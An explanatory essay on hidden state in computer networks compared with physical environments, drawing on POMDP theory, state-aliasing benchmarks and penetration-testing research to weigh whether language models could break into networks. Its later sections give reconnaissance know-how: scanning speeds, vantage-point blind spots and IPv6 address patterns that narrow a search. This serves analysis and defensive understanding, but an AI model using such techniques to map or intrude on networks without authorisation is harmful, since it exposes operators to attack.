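# Partial observability and hidden state in computer networks compared with physical environments

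## What does it mean for part of an environment to be hidden?

An environment is partially observable when the information an agent currently receives is not enough to determine the environment's state. A robot's sensors, for example, cover only a small part of the building it moves through. Similarly, a person or program working from one machine on a computer network usually cannot tell which other machines exist, what software they run or which passwords give access to them.

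A robot at the door of an unlit building can see only the few metres of corridor its lamp reaches. It has no floor plan and can't tell which inner doors are locked. It can find out more only by going in, turning corners and trying handles. A program that has one address in an unfamiliar network is in a similar position. It can send a message to that address and read the reply, if one comes, but anything behind the address is hidden from it. *Shell or Nothing* (2025), which proposes a test for automated security tools, describes real security testers as starting in much the same way, with little or no prior information beyond an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on a network).

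Whether the two cases are alike matters for a dispute about language models. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a critic of these models, told an audience in April 2026 that current AI systems are "completely helpless" in the physical world and that almost no AI agents can predict the outcomes of their own actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He thinks they lack a world model, an internal means of predicting how the environment will respond to an action. But in *AI for the Real World*, an interview on anneliesgamble's Substack, he grants that language models work well in coding and mathematics, because there the manipulation of symbols is itself "the substrate of reasoning". He names only those two domains. Computer networks might seem to belong with them, since they consist of code and mostly return text, and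 some people hold that digital environments demand less world modelling than physical ones.

If breaking into a computer network doesn't require a world model, then lacking one won't do much to stop a language model from breaking in, no matter how clumsy the same model would be in a kitchen. If it does require one, then either language models will fail in networks for the same reason they fail in kitchens, or their successes in networks are evidence that they have something that works as a world model.

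Hidden state is the main objection to the idea that networks are easy in this way. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, describes the digital world as governed by largely deterministic code, where anyone can check a prediction by running the code. That is true for someone who has the code and its settings, but the program with one address has neither. LeCun's definition of a world model, as Brown University reports it, starts from "the current state of the world" and predicts the next one, but an agent doesn't have that starting point when part of the state is hidden. Under the definition in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a world model has to represent hidden variables and how observations arise from them, as well as the effects of actions, because the true state is generally hidden.

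### State, observation, history and belief

The *state* is everything about an environment that affects what happens next. For the robot, it includes the walls, the locks, the furniture and the robot's own position. It doesn't include the colour of the paint, unless the paint interferes with the camera. Given the current state and the next action, earlier events do not affect what happens next.

An *observation* is what the agent receives after an action, and it may leave out part of the state. Sometimes it leaves out nearly everything that changed. For example, *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file can alter a computer's state without producing any informative output. According to artint.info's *Agent Design Space*, an environment becomes partially observable when many possible states produce the same stimulus or when the stimulus is misleading. The first case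 is called state aliasing if the same action would have different outcomes in those states.

The *history* is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. A *belief state* is a probability distribution over the states the environment may be in, given that history. It includes how uncertain the agent is, as well as which state is most likely. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an office robot that may be almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If the robot kept only the likelier floor, it would have no reason to stop and read a sign on the wall.

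A belief also contains more information than a list of separate odds. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two cells, each of which has an even chance of containing an object. In one belief, exactly one cell is full; in the other, both are full or both are empty. Each cell has the same odds in both beliefs, but the beliefs have no possible state in common. A network equivalent would be two machines, each with an even chance of running an outdated program. If an administrator set up both from the same template, finding the program on one machine means that the other has it too, but if the administrator moved a single copy between them, it means that the other does not.

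### What the state of a network contains

A *host* is a machine attached to a network. It may be physical, like a laptop or printer, or virtual, meaning a simulated computer that shares hardware with others.

A *service* is a program on a host that answers requests from the network, such as a web server or a remote-login program. One host can run several services, and each listens at a *port*, a numbered entry point on the host.

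*Configuration* covers the software, versions, settings and permissions of a host or a whole network. Two hosts with the same web server can respond differently because one has an older version or gives visitors wider permissions.

A *credential* is a secret, such as a password or key, that grants access. It may be only a few bytes long, but whether an agent holds it can determine the results of many of the agent's other actions.

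A network's *topology* is how its parts are connected. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) gives an example with eleven machines in five subnetworks. Machines in the same subnetwork can all communicate with one another. Only one subnetwork connects directly to the outside world, and two can be reached only through a machine in a third subnetwork.

A *firewall* filters such a connection, letting some traffic through and blocking the rest. Its rules can differ by direction. In one of Schwartz's examples, the firewall allows remote login in one direction and file transfer and web traffic in the other. The attacker in Schwartz's simulator cannot read these rules and has to infer them from what succeeds and what fails.

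A *probe* is a message that an agent sends to learn something from the reply or the lack of one. It is the closest equivalent in a network to shining a lamp down a corridor, though it may also set off an alarm.

A *foothold* is control of one host inside a network, from which an agent may be able to reach others. Like getting through the front door of a building, gaining a foothold changes both what the agent can do and what it can observe.

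Much of the evidence on acting in unfamiliar networks comes from *penetration tests*, authorised attempts to break into a system in order to find its weaknesses. Schwartz describes the usual cycle: gather information, exploit a weakness, then use the new access to gather more, until the tester reaches the target. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) distinguishes black-box tests, in which the testers begin with no knowledge of the system, from white-box tests, in which they receive complete information. The network can be the same in both. Whether part of an environment is hidden therefore depends on the agent, and an intruder may spend days discovering information that the administrator already has in a spreadsheet.

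A *cyber range* is an isolated simulated network for training and testing. Its builders can use virtual machines, which Schwartz rates as faithful to real systems but resource-intensive to run. Experimenters know the whole state of a range, so they can compare what an agent concluded with what was there.

### The standard model

Researchers usually model acting under these conditions as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Chu and colleagues use a single POMDP for both physical and digital environments. The model has seven parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, b₀), and many versions add a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

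| Part | Meaning | Robot at the door | Program with one address |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | layouts, locks, positions | hosts, services, settings, access held |
| A | the actions | move, push, look | send a probe, log in, run a command |
| T(s, a, s′) | transition function: the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | a push may open a door or leave it shut | a valid password opens a session |
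| R(s, a) | reward for taking action a in state s | finding the right room, less the battery used | finding the right file, less the time spent |
| Ω | the possible observations | images, bumps | replies, error messages, silence |
| O(s′, a, o) | observation function: the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′ | a dim camera mistakes a shut door for an open one | a busy host fails to answer |
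| b₀ | initial belief: the probabilities before the first action | what buildings of this sort are like | what networks of this sort are like |

The model does not separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that every action can do both. For example, a robot that drives into a dead end learns that the dead end is there.

After each action a and observation o, the agent replaces its belief b with a new belief b′, using Bayes' rule:

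b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o given b and a)

The sum is the predicted probability that the action led to s′, taking into account every state the agent might have been in before. The factor O corrects this prediction according to how well s′ accounts for the observation. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a door is open with probability 0.3, and a sensor gives the right answer 90% of the time whether the door is open or shut. Looking does not move the door, so the prediction step leaves the probability at 0.3. The sensor then reads "open". The probability that the door is open and the sensor reads "open" is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that the door is shut and the sensor reads "open" is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The new belief that the door is open is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. This is below 0.9 because the door was more likely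 to be shut to begin with. If the sensor had read "shut", the belief would have dropped to 0.03 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.05.

The same figures can be used for a port. A second "open" reading would raise the belief that the port is open to about 0.97, but only if the sensor's errors are independent, and in a network they often are not. A firewall that discards one probe will also discard the next identical one, so an agent that treats ten unanswered probes as ten independent pieces of evidence will become very sure of something false. The model can account for this by including the firewall in the state.

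When an action does change something, the prediction step changes the belief. In an exercise from the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, a robot believes with probability 0.75 that a door is open and pushes it. A push opens a shut door 80% of the time, so the belief rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95 before any new reading. The robot's camera recognises an open door only 60% of the time and mistakes a shut one for open 20% of the time, but an "open" reading still raises the belief to about 0.98.

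### What hidden state is not

Textbooks distinguish several sources of difficulty that people group together as "uncertainty" in everyday speech. *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.2* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) lists these as separate dimensions of a problem: whether the agent can observe the state, whether actions have random effects, whether the agent must learn its knowledge, and how it represents the world.

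Random outcomes are the easiest to mistake for hidden state, since either can make an action fail. The difference appears when the action is repeated. Suppose that a certain request always works on hosts that run a particular service and never on others, and that 30% of hosts run it. An agent that treats this as a 30% chance on every attempt will calculate a 0.83 probability of at least one success in five tries on the same host. The true probability is still 0.3, because nothing about the host changes between tries. Schwartz describes automated attack planners that deliberately made this substitution, ignoring configurations and representing the attacker's ignorance as success probabilities. That kept the computation manageable but treated all machines as identical. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, also blurs the distinction. It gives observability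 and randomness separate headings, but then classes the open web as nondeterministic on the grounds that its behaviour is too hard to model.

Unknown rules are a different problem from hidden state. Alex's Notes on Russell and Norvig's AI textbook contrast solitaire, where the player knows every rule but cannot see the face-down cards, with a new computer game, where the player can see the whole map but doesn't know what the buttons do. The contrast matters for language models because they have learned from a great deal of documentation about how network software behaves, which gives them knowledge of the rules but not of a particular network's state. The documentation doesn't include, for example, which machines a company switched on last week or which password it chose for them.

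The size of an environment is separate from whether any of it is hidden. Chess has an astronomical number of possible positions, but the players can always see the current one. The door has only two states, yet which one it is in can still be hidden. Networks tend to be both large and partly hidden. In Schwartz's simulator, an attacker's knowledge of each service on each machine is "present", "absent" or "unknown", so three services on eleven machines already allow 3³³ combinations, about 5.6 quadrillion. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes an assistant in a company's digital workspace, whose state may include millions of files along with service settings and system logs. According to the paper, the assistant cannot hold all this in its input because of the scale and because of limits on what it may access. Search tools and longer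 inputs help with scale, but they don't let the assistant read a file it has no permission to open.

### When a history can stand in for the state

An agent that cannot observe the state can use memory to estimate it. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. It tries this twice and does not see the goal either time. A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would learn nothing from this, because the two observations are the same. By remembering its moves and observations, the robot can raise its estimate of the probability that it is in the easternmost cell from one third to 0.45 after the first move and about 0.74 after the second.

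In general, the belief state is a *sufficient statistic* for the history. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) calls this summary lossless, meaning that an agent that acts on its belief can do as well as one that keeps the entire record. Computing the belief exactly is seldom practical in a large environment, so agents often work from all or part of the record instead. Some problems need only a finite memory. The clearest case is an environment that does not change and gives accurate observations. Each fact the agent finds there remains true, so long enough notes will eventually describe the part of the state that matters.

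Simon and colleagues tested how much such notes help in simulated penetration tests on networks of five to eight hosts. The simulator generated a new network for every attempt. Each observation contained only the result of the latest action, so if one action revealed a host's operating system, the next observation no longer included it. The researchers trained several versions of one standard learning algorithm. One version received a running table of everything found so far, while others received the last few observations or used neural networks with built-in memory. The version with the table settled on a good strategy after about one million steps, compared with two million for the best version with built-in memory and four million for the remaining methods. It also earned more reward.

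The simulator suits note-taking unusually well because the agent's notes don't go out of date. Only four properties of a host ever change (whether the agent has discovered it, can reach it and has compromised it, and how much access the agent has), and they change through the agent's own actions. Administrators, for example, don't install updates during a run.

A language model that works through tools has a record of its earlier commands and their results by default, because they stay in its input until the space runs out. How much of the environment's state this record captures depends on the tool. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model trained to predict how digital environments respond, treats web search as stateless, so any state is in the conversation itself. Terminals and operating systems, by contrast, have an internal state that changes with every action, whether or not the change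 appears on the screen.

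## If a computer's output is text, is anything still hidden?

A language model can easily read what a terminal prints, but that doesn't mean it can observe everything about the computer. If an agent queries a machine for its web server version, the output gives the version in exact characters, and a manual usually explains what that version can do. Language models have been trained on many of these manuals, and text is the input they handle best. A robot, by contrast, has to work out from pixels where the table ends and the floor begins, and glare or an awkward viewing angle can make this harder.

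### The argument for reading

Most of the argument for this view comes from LeCun, although he applies it to code and mathematics rather than networks. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss why predicting text is so much easier than predicting video. LeCun says a model can't know which word comes next, but it can give every word a probability because "there's a finite number of possible words". Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. He gave anneliesgamble the example of a pen balanced on someone's hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall, but not exactly which way, so a system can't predict every pixel of the video correctly.

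A computer can also run a program or check a proof, so a model's output can be graded during training without waiting for a human opinion. LeCun repeated the contrast in Seoul in October 2026. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said next-word prediction gives excellent results in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

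*LLMs are world models*, by a physicist who writes as falkai, argues that written language is itself a world, no less valid than the physical one. The words so far are the state of that world, and each new word produces the next state. If so, language models already have a world model, but of written language rather than the physical world.

If a document's state is defined as its text so far, nothing is hidden from anyone who can read it. A terminal session also appears as text, but its next line depends on files, running programs and permissions that may not appear anywhere in the session so far. falkai also points out that people and robots can act on their physical surroundings and watch what happens, while the text a language model trains on is much more static. A live network is like physical surroundings in this respect, since it can respond to what an agent sends it.

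박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports another of LeCun's appearances in Seoul that day, where he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. He said current AI only replays knowledge that humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The exception for software matters because someone who breaks into a network works mostly with software, so it covers at least part of the danger he was dismissing. The exception would cover all of that danger if a network were like source code, which a model can read from top to bottom.

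LeCun's account of the physical world suggests why a computer network may still have hidden state when its output is text. He tells Manyika that exact prediction fails in the physical world because of noise, or because "we measure only partial information about the system". Text output removes most of the noise, but measurement can still be partial in any system larger than the part someone is looking at. LeCun's definition of a world model in the same conversation allows for this, since it starts from "your idea of the state of the world", which can be incomplete.

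### Format and sufficiency

In their survey, Chu and colleagues sort world models by the laws that govern each environment. Physical laws cover contact, collision, gravity and friction, and a model breaks them when it predicts that one object will pass through another. Digital laws cover the behaviour of programs, file systems and network protocols. A model breaks these when it predicts a successful call to a function that doesn't exist, or ignores an error code. A physics engine can check physical predictions, much as running the code checks digital ones. They add that digital transitions are mostly deterministic but branch heavily through error codes, permission checks and unusual cases.

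All of these differences concern the transition function T, which describes what an action does. The difference between text and images is a difference in the observation space Ω, which in the survey's shared POMDP may contain "pixels, tokens, audio, etc." Whether the state is hidden depends on the observation function O, which connects states to what the agent receives. An environment can therefore have deterministic transitions and purely textual observations and still reveal almost nothing about its state.

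It is easy to show that format alone cannot fix this. Suppose a translator g turns each observation o into a string g(o), and never gives two different observations the same string. The probability of reading g(o) in a state s′ is then exactly the probability of observing o there:

O(s′, a, g(o)) = O(s′, a, o)

If each possible observation is translated into its own distinct string, every term in the Bayesian belief update stays the same, so the agent ends up with the same belief. For example, a colour picture of 384 by 384 pixels consists of 442,368 numbers, which could be typed out as text. The list would contain everything in the picture, but no information about what was behind a cupboard in the scene. If several observations are given the same string, the agent loses information. Translation into text can therefore preserve or reduce the information in an observation but cannot add to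 it, although it can make the information far easier for a particular reader to use.

Text adventure games can hide information even though their output is text. The player types commands and the game prints what happens. If the game prints that a closed chest stands in the cellar, the player can read every word perfectly and still not know whether the chest contains a lamp or a snake. *Colossal Cave Adventure*, a game from the 1970s, has a maze in which many rooms share one description, "a maze of twisty little passages, all alike". The maze is a case of state aliasing, since the same move leads to different places depending on which of these rooms the player is in. Players traditionally get through it by dropping objects in the rooms, which changes what the game prints and helps them tell the rooms apart.

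An ordinary terminal can produce the same situation. Two windows can each show a bare prompt even though an earlier command in one of them switched to a different folder. The command that lists files will then give different results in the two windows, although they look identical.

### Identical screens, different futures

*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) measures how aliasing affects programs that predict how a phone will respond. These programs, called graphical user interface (GUI) world models, generate the next screen from the current screen and a proposed action, so that an agent can preview the action's result before taking it. Most of them receive only the current screen because a device's complete state is difficult to collect at scale.

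StateAliasBench, a test set built from real Android apps, contains 800 pairs of histories. The two histories in a pair end on the same screen and continue with the same action, but the phone's hidden state differs and so does the correct result. Suppose a user copies an address in one history and a phone number in the other, and both histories end at the same blank note. If the next action is "paste", the screen doesn't show which text will appear.

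The pairs cover four kinds of hidden state, with 200 pairs each: whether an object such as a file exists and where it is, what is on the clipboard, the order of items in a collection, and when a timer will go off. The researchers checked that the two screens were still identical after each predictor converted them into its own input format. They also carried out the action in the real app to confirm that the results differed.

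They then tested two existing predictors, Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B, and counted a pair as correct only if the predictor got both results right. The table gives the percentage of correct pairs, with Code2World-8B before the slash and gWorld-8B after it.

| What the predictor received | Objects and files | Clipboard | Ordered collections | Timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and action only | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
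| Also the full history | 2 / 14 | 51 / 46 | 0 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Also a state estimate derived from the history | 80 / 84 | 85 / 84 | 71.5 / 68 | 81 / 86.5 |
| Also the true hidden state | 85 / 93 | 100 / 98 | 84 / 84.5 | 95 / 100 |

The zeros in the top row follow from the design. A predictor that always gives the same output for the same input will give the same answer for both halves of a pair. The correct answers differ, so it can get at most one right. A predictor that picks its output at random might get some pairs right by luck. If it generates the first result with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, it matches both with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than a quarter.

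The paper proves a more general version using log loss, a score that penalises a predictor for giving low probability to what happens. When two histories look the same, the best shared prediction falls short of the best prediction made with knowledge of the history. The shortfall is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two true distributions of results are and is above zero whenever they differ. In the simplest case, the histories are equally likely and each leads with certainty to a different result. The best shared prediction then gives each result a probability of one half, and the shortfall is exactly one bit, which is the information needed to tell which history took place.

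This limit applies to any predictor that receives only the screen, however large the predictor is. Transcribing every screen into flawless prose would not remove the limit, because identical screens would produce identical transcripts. The missing fact may itself be text, such as the contents of the clipboard.

The top row therefore confirms that the pairs are sound and isn't a finding about these two predictors. The row below it is more informative but easy to misread. The full histories differ within each pair, but adding them helped much only with the clipboard. With objects and files, it reduced Code2World-8B's rate of correct individual results from 29% to 12%. But the researchers did no further training on either predictor, and neither had learned to use a history. The scores of 0 to 51% measure how systems built to look at one screen perform when given a long record, so they are poor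 evidence about a language-model agent that always works from its own record.

The histories contained most of the missing information. The researchers trained a small separate model, with about two billion parameters, to read a history and write out the hidden state. It recovered the state exactly in 88.63% of cases. Given its estimates, the frozen predictors got 68 to 86.5% of pairs right.

The scores with the true state, 84 to 100%, also need some caution. A fixed piece of software combined the state with the proposed action, worked out the relevant consequence and passed it to each predictor in a suitable form. The predictors therefore didn't have to work out the consequence from a bare fact, such as the contents of the clipboard. The software added no information about the phone beyond the state itself, so the result does show that the predictors had been missing the state, but not that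 they could have reasoned from it to the consequence without help.

*The GUI Is Not the State* acknowledges that an agent, unlike these predictors, can open another screen and look. That may be partly why better predictions helped agents only modestly on AndroidWorld, a general test of phone tasks that doesn't specifically target hidden state. An agent using GPT-5.4 completed 56.03% of the tasks alone, 58.62% when it could consult Code2World-8B, and 60.34% when that predictor also received the recovered state. For an agent using a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, giving the predictor the recovered state raised the success rate from 44.83% to 47.41%, or three more tasks.

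### What a desktop screen leaves out

Desktop computers have more places for state to hide. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, divide a desktop's state into five parts:

s = (v, h, p, r, c)

The visible interface is v. Hidden application state, h, includes the clipboard, the current selection, unsaved edits and which window will receive the next keystroke. Persistent state, p, consists of files, saved documents and attachments. Runtime state, r, covers whether each program is running or frozen. Task context, c, includes the user's corrections and safety constraints. It belongs to the job rather than the machine, but it affects what the agent should do next.

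A screenshot is a rendering of the computer's state, and very different states can look almost the same. A saved document and an unsaved one may differ by a single character in the title bar. The picture can also change when nothing that matters has, as when a cursor blinks. The agent usually sees separate screenshots rather than a video, so notifications, background programs and other events can change the desktop between them.

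The paper sets out this division carefully, but its test mostly measures something else. In one task, a model puts three screenshots in chronological order, sometimes after picking out one that comes from a different recording. The best models got 65.1% of the ordinary sets right and 65.7% of the sets with a stray screenshot, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. In the other task, a model sees the screen before and after an action and identifies the action. Models did much better on clicks than on drags, with best scores of 0.96 and 0.76 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses.

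Human reviewers had removed any item that couldn't be answered from the pictures alone, keeping 62.7% of the candidates. The remaining mistakes are therefore failures to interpret information that was on the screen. StateAliasBench tests cases where the information isn't on the screen, so careful interpretation can't help. Real tasks involve both problems. Pillai and colleagues list trouble recovering hidden state among the known failures on OSWorld 2.0, a test built from long professional workflows. The best agent fully completed 20.6% of its tasks.

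### The same rooms in words and in pictures

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment with hidden parts that an agent can explore once through text and once through images. Comparing the two can show how much of the difficulty comes from format. The standard layout has three connected rooms, each six squares by six, with four objects in each room. The agent knows from the start how many rooms there are and what the objects are, but not where anything is. It can turn, look at the 90 degrees in front of it, and go to any object it can see. It decides when to stop, within a limit of 20 steps.

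In the text version, each look returns a description such as "chair is front-left and near", while in the image version it returns a picture of the same scene. The agent then answers questions about the layout, such as which direction one object lies from another, or what someone standing at a certain point would see. The researchers used 100 layouts and asked 2,700 questions in each version.

| | Score with images | Steps with images | Score with text | Steps with text |
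|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 13.6 | 81.5% | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 17.2 | 72.0% | 11.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.6% | 19.6 | 65.9% | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.3% | 16.3 | 36.8% | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.6V | 14.4% | 15.0 | 16.8% | 14.5 |
| People | 96.4% | 9.8 | 86.7% | 10.8 |
| People with measuring tools | 99.0% | 11.1 | 99.0% | 12.8 |

Every model did better with text, and the three strongest gained between 24 and 36 percentage points. The models all date from 2025, so the comparison between formats is more useful than the absolute scores, which are now out of date. People did better with pictures, though only three took part, on five layouts in each format. So text is easier for these models but not inherently easier.

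This is more striking because the text contains less information than a picture, which gives finer clues to distance. "Near" means anywhere up to two squares away, "slightly far" means between four and eight, and "front-left" covers an angle of 22.5 degrees, so one description can fit several positions. An agent working from text has to combine descriptions from different viewpoints to locate an object. People did this almost perfectly once they had protractors and compasses.

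Zhang and colleagues measured how far each agent had got with this. If an object could be in any of M positions at the start and C of them still fit everything the agent has observed, the score for that object is

1 − log₂ C ÷ log₂ M

The overall score is the average over all objects. Narrowing an object down from 64 possible positions to 4 gives 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67, and only a single remaining position gives 1. A simple program that chose its viewpoints to remove as much ambiguity as possible located every object, but none of the language models did. GPT-5.2 learned a lot early on and then tended to stop too soon. It went through each new door as soon as it found one, often leaving the previous room half explored. Gemini 3 Pro usually looked all around a room before moving on.

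The researchers could also separate exploring from reasoning by giving a model the record of a program's exploration. One of their programs turned around at each location until it had seen everything, which took about nine steps. In the image version, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% with this program's record, 11.1 points more than when it explored for itself. In the text version, it scored 83.9% with the record, a gain of 11.9 points. Gemini 3 Pro gained 3.2 points in the image version and 5.2 in the text version. Both models scored much higher with text than with images, but having to find the information themselves lowered their scores by at least as much.

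The paper reports that the gap between exploring and being shown grows with the number of rooms, but the results for models working from text were mixed. From two rooms to four, the gap grew from 14.5 to 20.5 points for GPT-5.2 and shrank from 6.1 to 3.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

To see where the image version went wrong, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write out a map after each step. From images, the models correctly reported which way newly seen objects were facing only 33.5% and 43.8% of the time, respectively. From text they were almost always right, as one would expect when the description includes the answer. Even with text, though, they had more trouble keeping the map correct and identifying what was missing from it. Their estimates of where previously seen objects were located got worse in about a third of the checks, and they scored 64.5% and 79.2% at recognising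 which places they had not yet observed.

In the text version, the simulator generated accurate descriptions from the exact state of the room, with every object correctly named. A robot in a real kitchen can't count on that help. Somebody would have to build a system to produce the descriptions, and it would make mistakes. Computers routinely provide this kind of description, because a program that reports its version number or lists its files is already producing symbols. The readable-text view is right that this gives a language model a real advantage in a network.

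The same experiment indicates how far that advantage goes:

| What the model worked from | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Images from its own exploration | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Text from its own exploration | 72.0% | 81.5% |
| Text from the nine-step program | 83.9% | 86.7% |
| The true map | about 95% | about 95% |

The largest single improvement in the table came from replacing images with text, which removes most of the difficulty of perception. The remaining gains came from choosing better places to look and from knowing the whole layout. A language-model agent in a network already receives its observations as text, so it starts from the second row. How much it can improve from there depends partly on its skill and partly on which facts about a network anyone can obtain by querying it.

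## What is hidden in a network, and what does it take to reveal it?

How much an agent can learn about a network by querying it depends on what the agent wants to know and where it queries from. Anyone on the internet can quickly find out whether a particular web server answers. A complete list of a company's machines is hard to get, even for the company, and a good encryption key never appears in anything the server sends.

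### Which hosts exist

The most basic hidden fact about a network address is whether a machine is using it. The closest physical counterpart is an object hidden from view, such as a chair behind a sofa, which someone can find by looking in the right place.

The older addressing system, IPv4, uses 32-bit numbers, so it has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible addresses, few enough to probe them all. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) presented ZMap, a program that does this from a single computer. On an ordinary office connection at the University of Michigan, it sent about 1.4 million probes a second and checked one port on every public address in under 45 minutes. The ZMap Project now reports a time of five minutes on a connection ten times as fast.

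The 2013 team sent increasing numbers of probes to each address, and the number of hosts found levelled off after about eight. From this they estimated that one probe per address finds about 98% of the hosts listening at that moment. But the test could not detect a host that ignored all traffic from Michigan, however many probes they sent.

*On the Origin of Scanning* (Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues, 2020) compared synchronised scans run in late 2019 from universities in five countries and from Censys, a company that scans the internet continuously. With a single probe per address, a vantage point missed on average 1.6 to 8.4% of hosts with an ordinary web service (HTTP), 1.5 to 4.6% of those with an encrypted web service (HTTPS), and 8.3 to 18.2% of those with SSH, a remote-login service, depending on its location. Nobody has a complete list of the internet's hosts, so the researchers calculated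 these percentages from the total number of hosts that at least one vantage point had reached. That total excludes hosts that responded to none of the scans, so the true miss rates could be higher.

Random loss of messages doesn't explain these gaps. If each probe had an independent 4% chance of failing, two probes would miss only 0.16% of hosts, but when one probe failed, a second sent straight after it almost always failed too. Probing from two or three well-separated vantage points worked much better, together reaching 98 to 99% of web hosts. Similarly, staring longer from the same spot doesn't reveal the chair behind the sofa.

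Scanning can also make a network harder to observe. Some operators block Censys because it scans so much, and in these tests it couldn't reach 27% of the hosts in South Africa or 43% of those in Bangladesh.

Trying every address stops working under IPv6, the newer system. A standard subnet leaves 64 bits of the address free, so it has room for 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, hosts. At 1.4 million probes a second, checking one port on all of them would take

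2⁶⁴ ÷ 1,400,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ seconds ≈ 418,000 years

*Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) gives the company's current rate as about 26.5 million probes a second. At that rate, scanning every address in one subnet would still take roughly 22,000 years, and a typical organisation may have room for some 65,000 subnets.

Many addresses follow a pattern, though, and an observer who knows the pattern can skip nearly all the others. Gont and Chown (2016), in *Network Reconnaissance in IPv6 Networks*, work through several cases. One traditional method builds the last 64 bits of the address from the 48-bit hardware number of the host's network card. It fills the extra 16 bits with a fixed value. The first 24 bits of the hardware number identify the card's maker, so an observer who can guess the maker has only the rest to search:

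64 − 16 − 24 = 24 bits, or about 16.8 million addresses

At its 2013 speed, ZMap could scan that in 12 seconds. Administrators who number servers by hand often choose addresses that end in 1, 2, 3 and so on, which makes the servers even easier to find. A scan finds most of these within the first 65,536 addresses, and often within the first 256.

Gont and Chown collected measurements of how common some of these patterns were:

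| Type of host | Mostly zeros, then a small number | Contains an IPv4 address | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web servers | 56.9% | 25.4% | 6.2% |
| Name servers | 56.6% | 22.1% | 3.1% |
| Mail servers | 92.7% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Clients (machines that send requests, such as laptops) | 6.2% | 14.3% | 69.7% |

These measurements are at least a decade old. Gont and Chown expected addresses based on hardware numbers to become rarer as newer methods, which leave no pattern, replaced them.

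In the standard model, knowledge of administrators' habits is part of the initial belief b₀. Knowing that an administrator numbers servers from 1 upwards doesn't change the number of possible addresses in a subnet, but it puts nearly all the probability on a few of them. Similarly, someone looking for a fork in an unfamiliar kitchen starts with the drawers.

An observer's position matters even more under IPv6, because a host inside the subnet can send one message to all its neighbours at once. Some systems ignore such messages, but the observer can find those that answer without guessing their addresses. Organisations also publish many of their servers' addresses in the Domain Name System, the internet's public directory, so that others can send them mail.

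### How hosts connect

Knowing that a machine is on a network doesn't reveal which paths lead to it, just as knowing that a room exists doesn't reveal which doors lead to it. Gont and Chown sort the ways of investigating a network by the access they require. Someone with no special access can run traceroute, a standard tool that lists the routers along the path to a destination. Listening to routers exchange information about routes requires being on the local network, and reading a router's own table requires a login. Learning more about a network's topology therefore depends mostly on having more access rather than more time.

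Each trace shows one path from one place, and combining many traces into a map is a difficult inference problem. The addresses may hold clues, because some organisations number their subnets in order or after their buildings. Learning part of the numbering plan then helps to predict the rest.

Whether a network appears reachable can also depend on where the observer is. Wan and colleagues found more than 100 American networks that were entirely unreachable from Brazil, most of them belonging to small financial, healthcare and utility companies. Just over 1% of Japanese web servers and 2% of Australian ones answered only requests from within their own country. An observer in Brazil who gets no reply can't tell a network that blocks Brazil from one that is switched off, which is another case of state aliasing. Short-lived faults also change what an observer can reach. In nearly a quarter of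 the networks the researchers probed, the vantage point with the best view in one round had the worst in the next.

A reply can also mislead. In *LZR*, Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric found firewalls that accept connections on behalf of every address behind them, including unused ones, but never let the caller send any data. Every internet message carries a counter that each router reduces by one. From these counters, the researchers could tell that the first reply had started one step closer to the observer than later replies, so a device on the way must have sent it. One network belonging to the State of Florida accounted for 16% of these replies across the whole internet.

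Public scans also stop at the edge of most private networks. Many homes and offices put all their machines behind a router that shares one public address among them, and Censys doesn't try to reach those machines.

### Software and settings

A host's software and settings are hidden from view, like the inside of a machine with its cover on. Someone outside can learn a good deal about them from how the host responds, but has to find the right port to test. Web servers conventionally listen on port 80, or on port 443 for encrypted connections, but a host has about 65,000 ports, and an administrator can put a service on almost any of them.

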